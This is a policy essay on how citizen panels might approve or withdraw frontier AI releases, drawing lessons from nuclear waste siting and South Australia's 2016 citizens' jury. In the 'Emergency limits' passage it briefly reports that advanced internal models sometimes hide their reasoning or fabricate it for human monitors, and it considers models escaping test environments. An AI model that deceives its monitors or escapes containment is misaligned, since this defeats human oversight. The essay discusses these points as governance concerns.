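A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can stop serving it within hours, as Anthropic did when the government made it withdraw two models in June. An open-weight developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. Deleting the published file later does not remove those copies, and the developer cannot withdraw stolen weights either.

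A panel can approve a hosted model on a trial basis, but it can't undo the release of a model's weights. It should therefore demand stronger evidence before approving the release of weights and consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

Withdrawing a hosted model isn't a complete remedy either. If someone has already saved the model's instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can't take them back. Rival developers would also keep whatever they had copied from the model.

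### Whether delay hands the lead to rivals

How strong the objection is that waiting for citizens would let China win depends on what a company may do in the meantime.

Suppose a company releases a model every 75 days, and a panel takes 38 days to review each one. If the company can keep building the next model during the review, every release comes 38 days late, but releases are still 75 days apart. If it has to stop work until the panel decides, the gap grows to 113 days and the company releases about a third fewer models a year.

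A country whose best models are months ahead can tolerate a 38-day lag. A six-month wait for a new panel might use up the whole lead, which is a good reason to have a pool. A late release also costs revenue, and some customers might choose a foreign model, but American competitors would all face the same wait.

The objection is more serious when a panel rules on internal deployment. The company could still use its previous model for research, but the extra help it would lose from the new one may be large, and a rival government would not make its own companies wait. This is the hardest choice about timing, because an early verdict prevents the most harm but also gives rivals the most advantage. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees at leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, which would reduce that advantage by making rivals wait too.

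### Rules for the time before a verdict

Landemore proposes three tiers of consultation, starting with the fastest and replacing its results as the slower ones finish. First, AI models would ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. Next, people would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

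The fast tier is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity, and the developers would control the models that summarize the users' answers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to compress the range of moral views.

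Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and relies on the later tiers to correct it. If nobody paid for those tiers, the draft written by the companies' own models would stand, so the draft should expire on a fixed date unless an assembly renews it. The rivalry objection barely applies to her plan, but only because the plan doesn't delay any release. The plan could supply a provisional risk limit, but even its fastest tier is too slow to judge a single model.

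**Emergency limits.** A panel might set limits in advance that let the regulator shut down any model that breaks out of its test environment, or whose safeguards fail ten times as often as the developer estimated. The shutdown order should last at least 38 days, to give a panel from the pool time to decide whether to extend it. Companies would lose no time in a race unless something went wrong. But the rule works only if somebody notices the problem, and Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors. The panel would also have to update the limits as models gained new abilities.

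**Refusal by default.** The rules could make a developer wait until the panel approves a release. This would give the developer a reason to hand over evidence quickly, whereas under automatic approval it could stall until time ran out. Kornbluh wants an AI law with default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline. Congress wrote such a rule for hazardous waste in 1984, banning the disposal of untreated waste on land from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then.

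Opponents of a model could abuse refusal by default by dragging out the hearings, and a government could block every release by not funding the panel. The rivalry objection is strongest against this rule because the delay has no limit. A deadline would fix that by requiring the legislature to decide by open vote if the panel hadn't voted after 38 days. Refusal by default makes most sense for published weights, since a mistaken approval can't be reversed.

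**Provisional approval.** A panel or regulator could let a developer release a hosted model to a limited number of customers for 90 days, with a full hearing before the period ends. The developer would lose almost no time to rivals, and panel members would see how people use the model. If a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year were spread evenly, the public would face a risk of about 1 in 40,000 during the trial. But the risk might be concentrated in the first days, when attackers look for ways past the safeguards.

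By the end of the trial, hospitals and businesses might depend on the model, and panel members could feel obliged to renew its approval. Approval should therefore lapse automatically, and customers should know the expiry date from the start. The developer should also have to prove beforehand that it can turn the model off. According to Kornbluh, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed that the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models.

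## Staged consent in nuclear waste siting

Under provisional approval, people agree to one step at a time. Some governments have looked for places to bury nuclear waste this way for decades, and have let nearby residents refuse along the way. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and most nuclear countries plan to put it in a deep repository, a network of tunnels and vaults hundreds of meters underground. *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle* (Owens, 2026) reports that engineers have mostly solved the technical problems, but that politically acceptable sites are hard to find.

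The United States tried to impose a nuclear waste site in 1987, when Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months. The state kept fighting the project, and the federal government cut its funding in 2009 and 2010. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, counts 80 sites that still store spent fuel, 26 of them without a working reactor. The government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments because it promised to take the fuel away and has not done so.

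President Obama's Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future reported in January 2012. According to The Algoma News' *Handle With Care* (2026), its main finding was that Yucca Mountain failed because of the process and not the science, since the people who would live next to it had never agreed. Nevada, however, also disputed the geology. The commission recommended consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer and can back out.

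### How the procedure works

Britain has written down the steps in unusual detail, in the UK government's *Implementing geological disposal* (2018):

1. Anyone can propose an area. The developer, now called Nuclear Waste Services, forms a working group with an independent chair and invites the main local councils.
2. A community partnership of about 12 people takes over. It includes residents, the developer and at least one main council.
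3. The area gets up to £1 million a year for local projects, and up to £2.5 million a year once deep drilling starts. Separate money pays for public meetings, research and independent scientific advice.
4. The councils can withdraw the area at any time before the final test.
5. Residents give a final answer by referendum, formal consultation or representative poll. The partnership chooses the method.
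6. If they refuse, the search ends there. If they agree, the right to withdraw ends, and the developer can apply for planning and safety permits.

Nuclear Waste Services' *What is a Test of Public Support?* defines who may vote on hosting a repository. The community consists of every electoral ward that would contain part of the repository, its supporting works or its links to the nearest port, railhead or main road, plus wards that would be physically affected in a direct way. Voters must be on the electoral roll there, so owners of second homes may not qualify. People who live farther along the waste's route have no vote.

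The right to withdraw is limited. If several main councils sit on the partnership, all of them must agree before the area can leave. One council can withdraw on its own, but the search can continue as long as another stays.

### Finland and Sweden

Finnish law lets a municipality veto a repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 in favor in January 2000, and parliament ratified the plan by 159 votes to 3 the next year. The waste company, Posiva, applied for an operating license in December 2021. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted the safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 and extended the deadline several times. The regulator approved the application in August 2026, and in October the government granted the world's first operating license for a spent fuel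 repository. Posiva still has to pass an inspection and has not set a starting date.

Swedish municipalities also have a veto, though the national government can override it in exceptional cases. The waste company SKB first looked for volunteers in the north. About 71% of voters in Storuman said no in a 1995 referendum, and 54% did in Malå in 1997. SKB left both places, so later candidates had reason to believe it would accept a refusal. It then concentrated on municipalities with nuclear plants and in 2009 picked Forsmark, in Östhammar. Östhammar planned a referendum for 2018 but canceled it after a court raised doubts about the copper waste canisters. Its council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in 2020, and construction began in 2025.

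Both host communities had lived beside reactors for decades, and many residents worked for the industry or knew people who did. This makes it hard to tell how much of their agreement came from the procedure rather than from familiarity with nuclear power.

### Canada

Ignace, a small township in northwestern Ontario, is a better test because it has no nuclear plant. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), the nonprofit responsible for Canada's spent fuel, began looking for a safe site with "informed and willing hosts". World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository* reports that 22 communities expressed interest and that the NWMO had narrowed the search to two areas by 2019. Each area had a municipality and an Indigenous nation, and the NWMO asked both whether they were willing to host the repository.

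| Area | Community | Who could vote | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | Ignace | Residents aged 16 and over | 495 yes, 133 no, 12 abstentions |
| Northwest | Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | Members (planned minimum age of 15) | Yes |
| Southwest | South Bruce | Municipal voters | 51.2% yes, a margin of 78 votes |
| Southwest | Saugeen Ojibway Nation | No vote held | None |

The 77% of Ignace voters who supported the site made up 46% of the township's eligible voters, who numbered 1,065 according to CTV News' *Northern Ont. community votes in favour hosting nuclear waste site*. The township also relied on an outside consultant who interviewed residents and a volunteer committee that weighed the results, and the council then agreed unanimously. Wabigoon Lake did not publish its vote count, according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2024) reposted, so outsiders can't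 tell how divided its members were.

The NWMO chose the northwestern area on November 28, 2024. It had wanted to decide by the end of that year, but Saugeen Ojibway Nation had said it would not vote before 2025. To its credit, the NWMO did not treat the lack of a vote as agreement.

Wabigoon Lake also agreed only to a phase of environmental and technical studies, not to the project itself, according to World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process*. In 2026 the federal government proposed listing the repository as a "project of national interest", which would speed up its regulatory review. If the review becomes less thorough, members will not get what they voted for.

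The neighboring city of Dryden objects for another reason. It provides services to the surrounding towns, and the NWMO's own assessments show that the organization expects the repository to have significant social and economic effects there. But unlike Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Dryden has no hosting agreement. ANS's *Canada* (2026) reports that in October the city decided to ask the federal government not to list the project. Dryden hasn't said that it opposes the repository.

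The same article describes a court ruling about a smaller waste site near Chalk River, in eastern Ontario. Kebaowek First Nation argued that the nuclear regulator's consultation fell short of the UN declaration on Indigenous rights, which calls for "free, prior, and informed consent". On October 16 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that Canada's 2021 act on the declaration guides future laws but does not add the declaration to existing ones. An Indigenous nation's power to refuse a waste site therefore depends largely on whether the developer grants it.

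### Britain

Britain's first search for communities willing to host a nuclear waste repository, which began in 2008, ended in a dispute over who counted as the community. In 2012 the polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 3,000 people in Cumbria, the county that contains the Sellafield nuclear site. In the borough of Copeland, 68% wanted their council to join the search for a site and 22% did not, while support across the whole sample was 53% (World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*). On January 30, 2013, Copeland's councillors voted 6 to 1 to continue, but county councillors voted 7 to 3 to stop. The county's vote ruled out both candidate areas, because the government had agreed that the borough and the county must both consent (World Nuclear News' *UK waste policy runs aground*). The borough leaders complained that the county had ignored most people in west Cumbria.

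Under the 2018 policy, an area stays in the search unless every main council on the partnership agrees to withdraw it, whereas under the old rule one council could stop the whole search. Even so, most of the areas that joined the new search are no longer in it. Nuclear Waste Services dropped Allerdale in 2023 for lack of suitable rock. World Nuclear News' *Holderness withdraws from UK repository siting process* reports that East Riding of Yorkshire Council voted 53 to 1 to leave in February 2024, a month after joining.

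Lincolnshire joined when the proposed site was a disused gas terminal, stayed for more than three years and received over £2 million for local projects. In early 2025 Nuclear Waste Services turned to open countryside, and the district council pulled out. BBC's *Council withdraws from nuclear waste talks* quotes the complaint that "the goalposts clearly moved". The county council's leader announced that he planned to withdraw the county too, but lost power in the May elections. His successor had promised to withdraw on his first day, and the council's executive did so unanimously on June 3.

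Only parts of west Cumbria remain under consideration. In May 2026, Nuclear Waste Services recommended which of them should go on to deep drilling, but by late November ministers had neither published the recommendation nor made a decision. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) quotes a local councillor who fears that people will "walk away". A community that has volunteered can lose patience when the government delays its decision.

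### American policy since 2012

The Department of Energy adopted a consent-based siting process in 2023, but only for temporary storage. It planned $26 million in grants to help communities learn about the subject. ExchangeMonitor's *New DOE consent based siting report arrives* (2023) reported that the first federal storage site was 10 or 15 years away and could open only if Congress changed the law.

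The Trump administration has turned to state governments, whose governors can volunteer a site without knowing whether anyone nearby is willing. Oklahoma, Louisiana, Idaho, Tennessee and Utah are competing to host nuclear campuses that might also take waste, according to *Nuclear waste delivers a political haymaker* (Camacho and Northey, 2026). West Virginia had also offered a site near Harpers Ferry, and residents learned of it when a newspaper obtained the documents. The governor called the report "fake news" and withdrew the offer days later (nuclear-news, *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out*, 2026).

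### Payments and bribes

Ignace received C$10 million (about $7.1 million), or about $6,700 for each eligible voter, in May 2026 under a hosting agreement it had signed shortly before its residents voted. The town is taking on a burden for the whole country, so it is fair for the country to pay. But the same payment can work as a bribe if a poor town feels it can't afford to refuse.

A community can refuse a repository more freely when it loses less by saying no. South Bruce qualified for C$4 million from the NWMO by declaring itself willing, so its voters had a financial reason to say yes even if the repository went elsewhere. Sweden's nuclear companies did better by promising the two finalists investments worth up to 2 billion kronor in total before picking a site in 2009, with three-quarters going to the one that lost. British areas receive money for taking part and keep what they have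 already been promised for that year if the final test goes against the repository. Lincolnshire's departure suggests that such grants don't buy consent, though critics can still say they bought the developer three years of access.

### Where an AI release differs

| | Nuclear repository | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One site | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Who can refuse | The host community | No community by itself |
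| Effect of a refusal | The developer looks elsewhere | The release stops for everyone |
| Time to decide | A decade or more | Weeks or months |
| The hazard | Already exists | Optional |

Governments can give a town a veto over a repository because they can ask another town if it refuses. SKB lost two candidates and still found a site. An AI developer can't ask a different public if the first one rejects a dangerous model, and if every affected community had a veto, almost nothing would be released. A data center's neighbors could volunteer to host it, but they would be agreeing to its noise and power use and could not consent for everyone else the model might harm.

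Benefit agreements don't scale up either. Paying 8 billion people at Ignace's rate would cost about $53 trillion. A developer could offer lower prices or a share of its profits, but nobody could avoid the risk by turning down the offer.

The most important difference is that nuclear waste already exists. About 80% of Britain's most hazardous waste is at Sellafield, and if west Cumbria refuses a repository, the waste will stay in buildings on the surface there, so residents are choosing between two risks. Refusing a frontier model before it is trained leaves no such hazard, although patients may wait longer for new medicines and a rival may build something similar. The developer therefore can't argue, as a waste company can, that somebody has to take the risk. Once the model exists, it is a little more like waste, because the company has to guard it against theft whatever a panel decides,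 which is another reason to ask citizens before training.

A decision on a single AI release also can't wait for decades of learning, but the public could debate a risk limit for years while a regulator applied the current limit.

### What a panel can borrow

Communities should get money for independent advice before they decide, and keep it whatever they decide. Sweden has paid environmental groups as well as municipalities to examine SKB's plans. In Canada, Kebaowek First Nation suspended its talks in September 2026, saying it had too little funding to develop its own legal framework for consent. The regulator denied this. An AI panel and the developer's critics would need a budget that the developer doesn't control.

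A panel could follow Wabigoon Lake's example and approve one stage at a time, starting with isolated testing and moving to limited internal use, then a few customers, then everyone. Suppose one user in a million would find a way to cause a serious accident. A trial with 100,000 customers would have only about a 10% chance of producing such an accident, while a release to 100 million people would produce about 100. The trial would limit the damage but would probably miss the flaw, so members shouldn't treat a trial without a serious accident as proof of safety.

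Finland's repository will eventually take about 3,300 canisters, but at most 60 a year. If something goes wrong in the first year, more than 98% of the waste will still be above ground. Publishing a model's weights is like burying every canister in one day, with no way to dig them up. A panel should keep its right to withdraw approval for as long as the developer hosts the model, and treat publication of the weights as a separate, final decision.

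Approval should also cover only what people agreed to. In Lincolnshire, the developer quickly lost trust when it changed the plan before explaining the change. Under the British policy, the developer and the community must settle, before the final test, how to handle any significant change in the types of waste. A similar rule for AI would end approval if the developer gives the model important new abilities or removes a safeguard.

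South Bruce's 78-vote margin was enough because the municipality had asked everyone and was counting actual votes. A 51 to 49 vote on a panel of 100 is almost no evidence of what the public would decide. Organizers should set the required majority before the hearings, and they should count an undecided panel as not having agreed, as happened with Saugeen.

Britain also gives each community only one final test, so that the developer can't keep asking until people give in. Without a similar limit, an AI developer could submit a rejected model to one new panel after another. If each panel independently had a 20% chance of approving it, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts would be 67%. A developer should have to show that it has changed the model or its safeguards before it can ask again.

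## South Australia's 2016 juries on nuclear waste

Australia has no nuclear power plants and very little spent fuel to bury. In 2016, the government of South Australia considered importing other countries' waste to make money, and asked citizens chosen by lottery whether it should. This choice is closer to a decision about releasing an AI model than Canada's and Britain's searches for waste sites are, because the state could refuse the danger without being left with waste to look after.

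### A forecast of A$100 billion

The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, had set up a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, in March 2015 under Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former state governor. The commission cost A$7.2 million (US$5.3 million) and heard 132 expert witnesses in sessions streamed online, according to World Nuclear News' *Australian Royal Commission delivers final report* (2016). In May 2016 Scarce reported that a nuclear power plant would not be profitable, but that storing and burying foreign waste would be. Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* puts the planned amounts at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic meters of intermediate-level waste.

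The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission expected A$257 billion in revenue and A$145 billion in costs over 120 years, according to Engineering News' *S Australia can safely increase nuclear participation, says report*. A surplus of A$100 billion over that period would be worth roughly A$490 per person per year in a state of about 1.7 million people. But A$32 billion of the surplus was reserved for closing and monitoring the site, and much of the income was decades away. Discounting at 4% a year, the commission valued the surplus at A$51 billion.

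Nobody had run a business like this, so the prices were guesses about what foreign governments would pay. If revenue were 20% lower than forecast and costs 20% higher, the surplus would fall from A$112 billion to about A$32 billion, barely enough to fill the reserve.

Scarce also made the project conditional on enough support across the state, the consent of the host community and the backing of both main political parties. The state government would have to own and control the site.

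### Two juries and a statewide consultation

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian research group that designs citizens' juries, planned how the public would take part. It warned that nobody reads royal commission reports and that most people assume officials have already made up their minds. A small jury would therefore decide what the state needed to discuss, and a much larger one would make a recommendation at the end. Weatherill said the large jury would "clarify the choices the Government will make", according to InDaily's *Citizens' Juries to decide nuclear future* (2016).

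For the first jury, organizers wrote to 25,000 random households. Participedia's *Get to Know Nuclear* (2016), a case study in an online encyclopedia of public participation, reports that 1,121 people registered, or about 4.5%. Organizers drew 54 of them, including four reserves, to match the state's population. By newDemocracy's count, 52 took part. The jurors met for four days in June and July to identify the parts of the royal commission's report "that everyone needs to discuss", and chose safety, trust, consent and economics.

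Officials then took those four topics to 120 places, including 31 Aboriginal communities. Weatherill (2016) told the state parliament, in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, that more than 50,000 people had taken part. He also cited a representative survey of 4,000 people, in which 43% supported pursuing a waste facility and 37% opposed it. Ian Hore-Lacy, in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, describes the same survey as asking about "further investigation", which is easier to support than a facility. He works for the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, and testified to the second jury.

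The second jury had to say "under what circumstances, if any", South Australia could take in other countries' nuclear waste for storage and disposal. This question appeared in the invitation, newDemocracy's *The Second Citizens’ Jury for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission’s Report* (2016), which went to randomly drawn households. The invitation offered A$500 and travel help to people from outside Adelaide, and barred anyone in paid political work. Organizers aimed for 350 members, including those from the first jury, and newDemocracy counted 328 at the sessions. They met on six days over three weekends between October 8 and November 6. Weatherill had promised to table their report in parliament unedited and to respond in public, but he had not promised to follow it, which made this L1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

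Jurors decided whom they wanted to hear from. According to Weatherill, more than 100 witnesses spoke to them over the six days, and Hore-Lacy describes a session in which several Aboriginal women addressed the whole jury. On October 29, five panels each held three 90-minute sessions, and each juror could attend three of the five panels. Hore-Lacy's panel had eight speakers with five minutes each, and he estimates that 200 to 220 jurors heard it. A juror could miss the panel on economics, or the one on consent, and still vote on the whole plan.

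### The verdict and the reasons

Two-thirds of the jurors did not want to pursue the plan "under any circumstances", and one-third would have pursued it under conditions set out in the report. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, the report's three grounds for refusing were too little information to support a yes, no Aboriginal consent and no confidence in the economic case.

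Aboriginal South Australians had good reason for suspicion, since Britain had tested atomic bombs on their land in the 1950s. Only about four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, roughly half the Indigenous share of the population. Weatherill said Aboriginal people had expected the majority to override them. Instead, the other jurors gave Aboriginal views a lot of weight, which he called one of the best results of the process. The witnesses probably contributed more to this than the four Indigenous jurors could have. An AI panel that cannot include many foreigners as members might likewise learn a good deal from hearing them in person.

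Jurors doubted the commission's economic modeling, and many doubted that any government could build and run the site properly. Safety was another reason, but it seems to have attracted less argument. Hore-Lacy noticed on Facebook that opponents who followed the hearings were mainly interested in trust, economics and consent, and hardly at all in his panel on safety.

Many jurors also thought they had no right to bind future generations. Their report listed the groups whose consent the project would need, so they evidently did not think their own vote could give consent for everyone.

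Some of the jury's reasons do not support a refusal "under any circumstances". Someone who refuses for lack of information might agree once she has it, and a better contract might resolve a doubt about prices. These are objections to the plan as it stood in November 2016. Only the objection about future generations, and perhaps the Aboriginal refusal, would justify rejecting every version of the plan. Weatherill took advantage of this difference when he told parliament that the jury opposed the proposal "in its current form", a much weaker position than the one two-thirds of its members had signed.

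The wording of the question helped create this problem. Because it included both "under what circumstances" and "if any", jurors could answer by setting conditions, as a panel setting a risk criterion would, or by accepting or rejecting the whole idea. The majority rejected the idea while the minority set conditions, so nobody learned what conditions the majority would have set if the state had gone ahead anyway.

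### Whether the jury was biased

Critics in industry thought opponents had packed the jury. A minority report that the jurors considered argued more carefully that people who read the question on the invitation and hated the idea had more reason to register.

The survey gives some idea of how strong this effect would have to be. Among people with an opinion, 46% were opposed (37 out of 80). The jury's two-thirds opposition has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If nobody changed their mind during the hearings, opponents must have been about 2.3 times as likely as supporters to end up on the jury. If there was no self-selection, nearly four in ten supporters must have switched sides. Self-selection and changes of mind probably both contributed, and the survey may have asked an easier question.

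Lyn Carson, who was newDemocracy's research director, defends the recruitment in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (2017). She says about 5% of the jurors held strong views, much as in the wider community. That is evidence against a takeover by activists, but people with mild doubts could still have been overrepresented. Organizers matched jurors to the population by traits such as age and gender, but not by attitude to nuclear waste. Putting the survey question on the registration form would have shown whether the jurors' attitudes also matched the public's.

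Hore-Lacy also complains that letting jurors choose witnesses biased the evidence, especially on economics, where the panel was "well loaded with sceptics". He may be right, but he also reports that all eight speakers on his safety panel were positive, and he thought they complemented one another well. The panels were unbalanced in both directions, and because jurors chose which panels to attend, some heard mostly one side.

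Haydon Manning, a political scientist at Flinders University in Adelaide who also appeared as a witness, said the process was chaotic as well as biased. Nigel McBride, who led the state's chamber of commerce, called the report "rushed" and said frightened people had defaulted to no. Opponents of the plan welcomed the result, though Green, who edits an anti-nuclear newsletter, had regarded the jury as part of an attempt to manufacture support. After the vote, Green Left's *South Australian ‘citizens’ jury’ rejects nuclear dump* (2016) praised the jury's finding as superb sense, both as science and as public policy. The Conservation Council of South Australia said it was clear that ordinary people had rejected the dump, according to the broadcaster SBS.

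newDemocracy's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* (2016) set one test of success, which was that people would later think the process fair whether or not they agreed with the decision. The process did badly on that test, because most of the public praise came from people who liked the decision and most of the complaints came from people who didn't.

### The organizers' own account

Carson's review is the most useful of these judgments because she admits faults that her own organization had good reason to play down. In the later stages, some jurors wore red dots on their name tags to signify no, which she compares to wearing a "GUILTY" pin on a criminal jury. Nobody can tell how many votes this pressure changed, but the foundation noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated, which would be 9% of the jury if each came from a different person.

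The government agency had six months to run the statewide program, though Carson thinks two years would have been ideal. The schedule was short because the state was losing jobs and the government wanted an answer before the next election. The fourth day of the final jury went well. Members discussed what they had learned in groups of seven, moved to new tables and did it again, then wrote up the best arguments on each side. But the fifth day ran late and used up time meant for drafting, which weakened the final report.

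The government also undermined its own process. Carson had wanted material that asked people open questions, but much of what officials handed out was promotional. Some jurors brought it along as proof that the government had already decided. The first day's speakers spent their time defending the royal commission's procedures, but jurors wanted to know what the state would build, how deep it would be and how much radiation would reach the surface.

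Some participants also spread a damaging rumor that newDemocracy's founder had energy interests through a family company and was rigging the process to get a yes. The company had sold its stake in a solar business in 2014, and a solar investor would have had more reason to want a no anyway. The organizers chose not to correct the claim because they worried about seeming to interfere, and Carson is still unsure whether that was right. The organizers could have avoided that decision by publishing their financial interests with the invitation.

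### After the vote

The plan lost its political support within days. The opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's backing, and an InDaily headline on November 11 called the repository "dead". The royal commission had said that support from both parties was essential, so Marshall's decision alone might have been enough to stop the plan.

Weatherill responded to the jury on November 15. He contrasted its refusal with the survey, in which more people supported the idea than opposed it, and concluded that only a referendum could show whether the state consented. He said that if the opposition supported the idea again and voters approved it, he would also give the local Aboriginal community a final veto over a site on its land. He would not change any laws for now, but he thought the discussion should continue.

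The referendum proposal is defensible if one believes that no panel can consent for the public. A survey of people who have heard little evidence is not obviously better than a verdict from people who have heard six days of it, and a referendum would settle which side had the majority. But Weatherill raised the idea only after the jury refused, and he might well have treated a yes as consent. To jurors who had just refused "under any circumstances", it looked as if the government would keep asking. A government that intends to hold a referendum whatever the panel decides should announce it before the first hearing.

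No referendum took place, and Premier Weatherill gave up the plan in 2017. It is hard to know how much the jury influenced this. Carson fairly points out that the jury proved its independence by reaching a result the government did not want. But Weatherill at first kept pursuing the idea, and he might have succeeded if the opposition had not changed its mind. A panel's refusal on AI could be just as easy to get around if the law does not specify its consequences.

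### When jurors judge the institutions

Much of the jury's answer to the government's question about nuclear waste was about the government itself. Supporters of the plan could reasonably object that the jury was supposed to weigh a risk against a benefit, and that the radioactivity of spent fuel in a deep vault does not depend on who is premier.

But the risk of a repository depends on who runs it. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 if managers follow the rules and 1 in 1,000 if they cut corners, and a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that they will cut corners. For her, the risk is:

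0.8 × 1/100,000 + 0.2 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/4,800

This is about 21 times the figure for a well-run site, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of bad management. A juror who studied only the geology would have missed most of the danger. The commission had insisted on state ownership for a project lasting 120 years, so the proposal depended on the government's competence. Weatherill lost office in March 2018, sixteen months after the verdict, so he could not have kept any promise he made about the site.

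Distrust was therefore a sound but incomplete answer to the question. Officials could not tell from it what would have earned the jurors' trust, or whether the jurors would have accepted the site under a better operator. Some of the distrust was also a reaction to glossy leaflets, which are weak evidence about whether engineers can seal a vault.

Members of an AI panel will probably do the same. A developer's estimate of the risk from a release assumes that the company will keep its safeguards in place, report problems and protect the model from theft. Several companies have already weakened pledges in their safety frameworks, and members would be right to take that into account. But if the experts' estimate already allows for broken promises, members who raise it for the same reason would count that risk twice. The briefing should therefore state which failures the estimate includes.

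Organizers could get a more useful answer by splitting the question into three:

1. If the company does everything it promises, would you accept this risk for these benefits?
2. How likely is it that the company, and the regulator that supervises it, will do what they promise?
3. What would have to change before you trusted them enough to say yes?

Someone who answers no to the first question objects to the risk itself, so better supervision would not satisfy them. It might satisfy someone who answers yes but gives low odds on the second question. The two-thirds in Adelaide probably included both kinds of juror.

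### Changes that would not have steered the result

A fair test of any reform is whether both supporters and opponents would have accepted it before anyone knew who was on the jury, and several reforms would pass.

| What went wrong | What organizers could change | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation printed the question | Reveal the subject only after people register, and record who then drops out | Some people won't register for an unnamed subject |
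| Jurors missed two panels in five | Have everyone hear the same core witnesses, with both sides on every panel | Fewer witnesses |
| A faction wore red dots | Ban all badges from the first day, and take private votes at the start, middle and end | Some members will resent the ban |
| Officials handed out promotional material | Have both sides check the briefing before anyone prints it | Several more weeks |
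| Whole weekends left little time to think | Hold the six days about three weeks apart | Fifteen weeks from first day to last |

Fifteen weeks would be far too long for a verdict on one AI release.

Other reforms would have steered the jury. Barring activists would have removed the most committed people from one side, and there is no neutral way to decide who counts as an activist. Telling jurors not to consider trust would have favored the government. Dropping "if any" from the question would have done the same, because jurors could then only have listed conditions for going ahead. Even the ban on badges is fair only if organizers announce it in advance, because a ban introduced after the red dots appeared would have been a ruling against the people wearing them.

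With hindsight, Carson would have split the large jury into seven local juries of 40 to 50 people. Each would have met for three or four days with its own witnesses, and then all seven would have met together for two or three more. She expects that conversation would have been better in these smaller groups, since the first jury was about that size and had worked well, and that the combined jury would still have been large enough to impress journalists.

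Splitting the jury has another advantage, which matters more for a disputed subject such as AI. If the seven juries had voted privately before meeting one another, and six had refused after hearing different witnesses, it would have been much harder to blame the result on one faction or one persuasive speaker. If they had split four to three, Weatherill would have known that the answer depended heavily on which jurors and witnesses took part.
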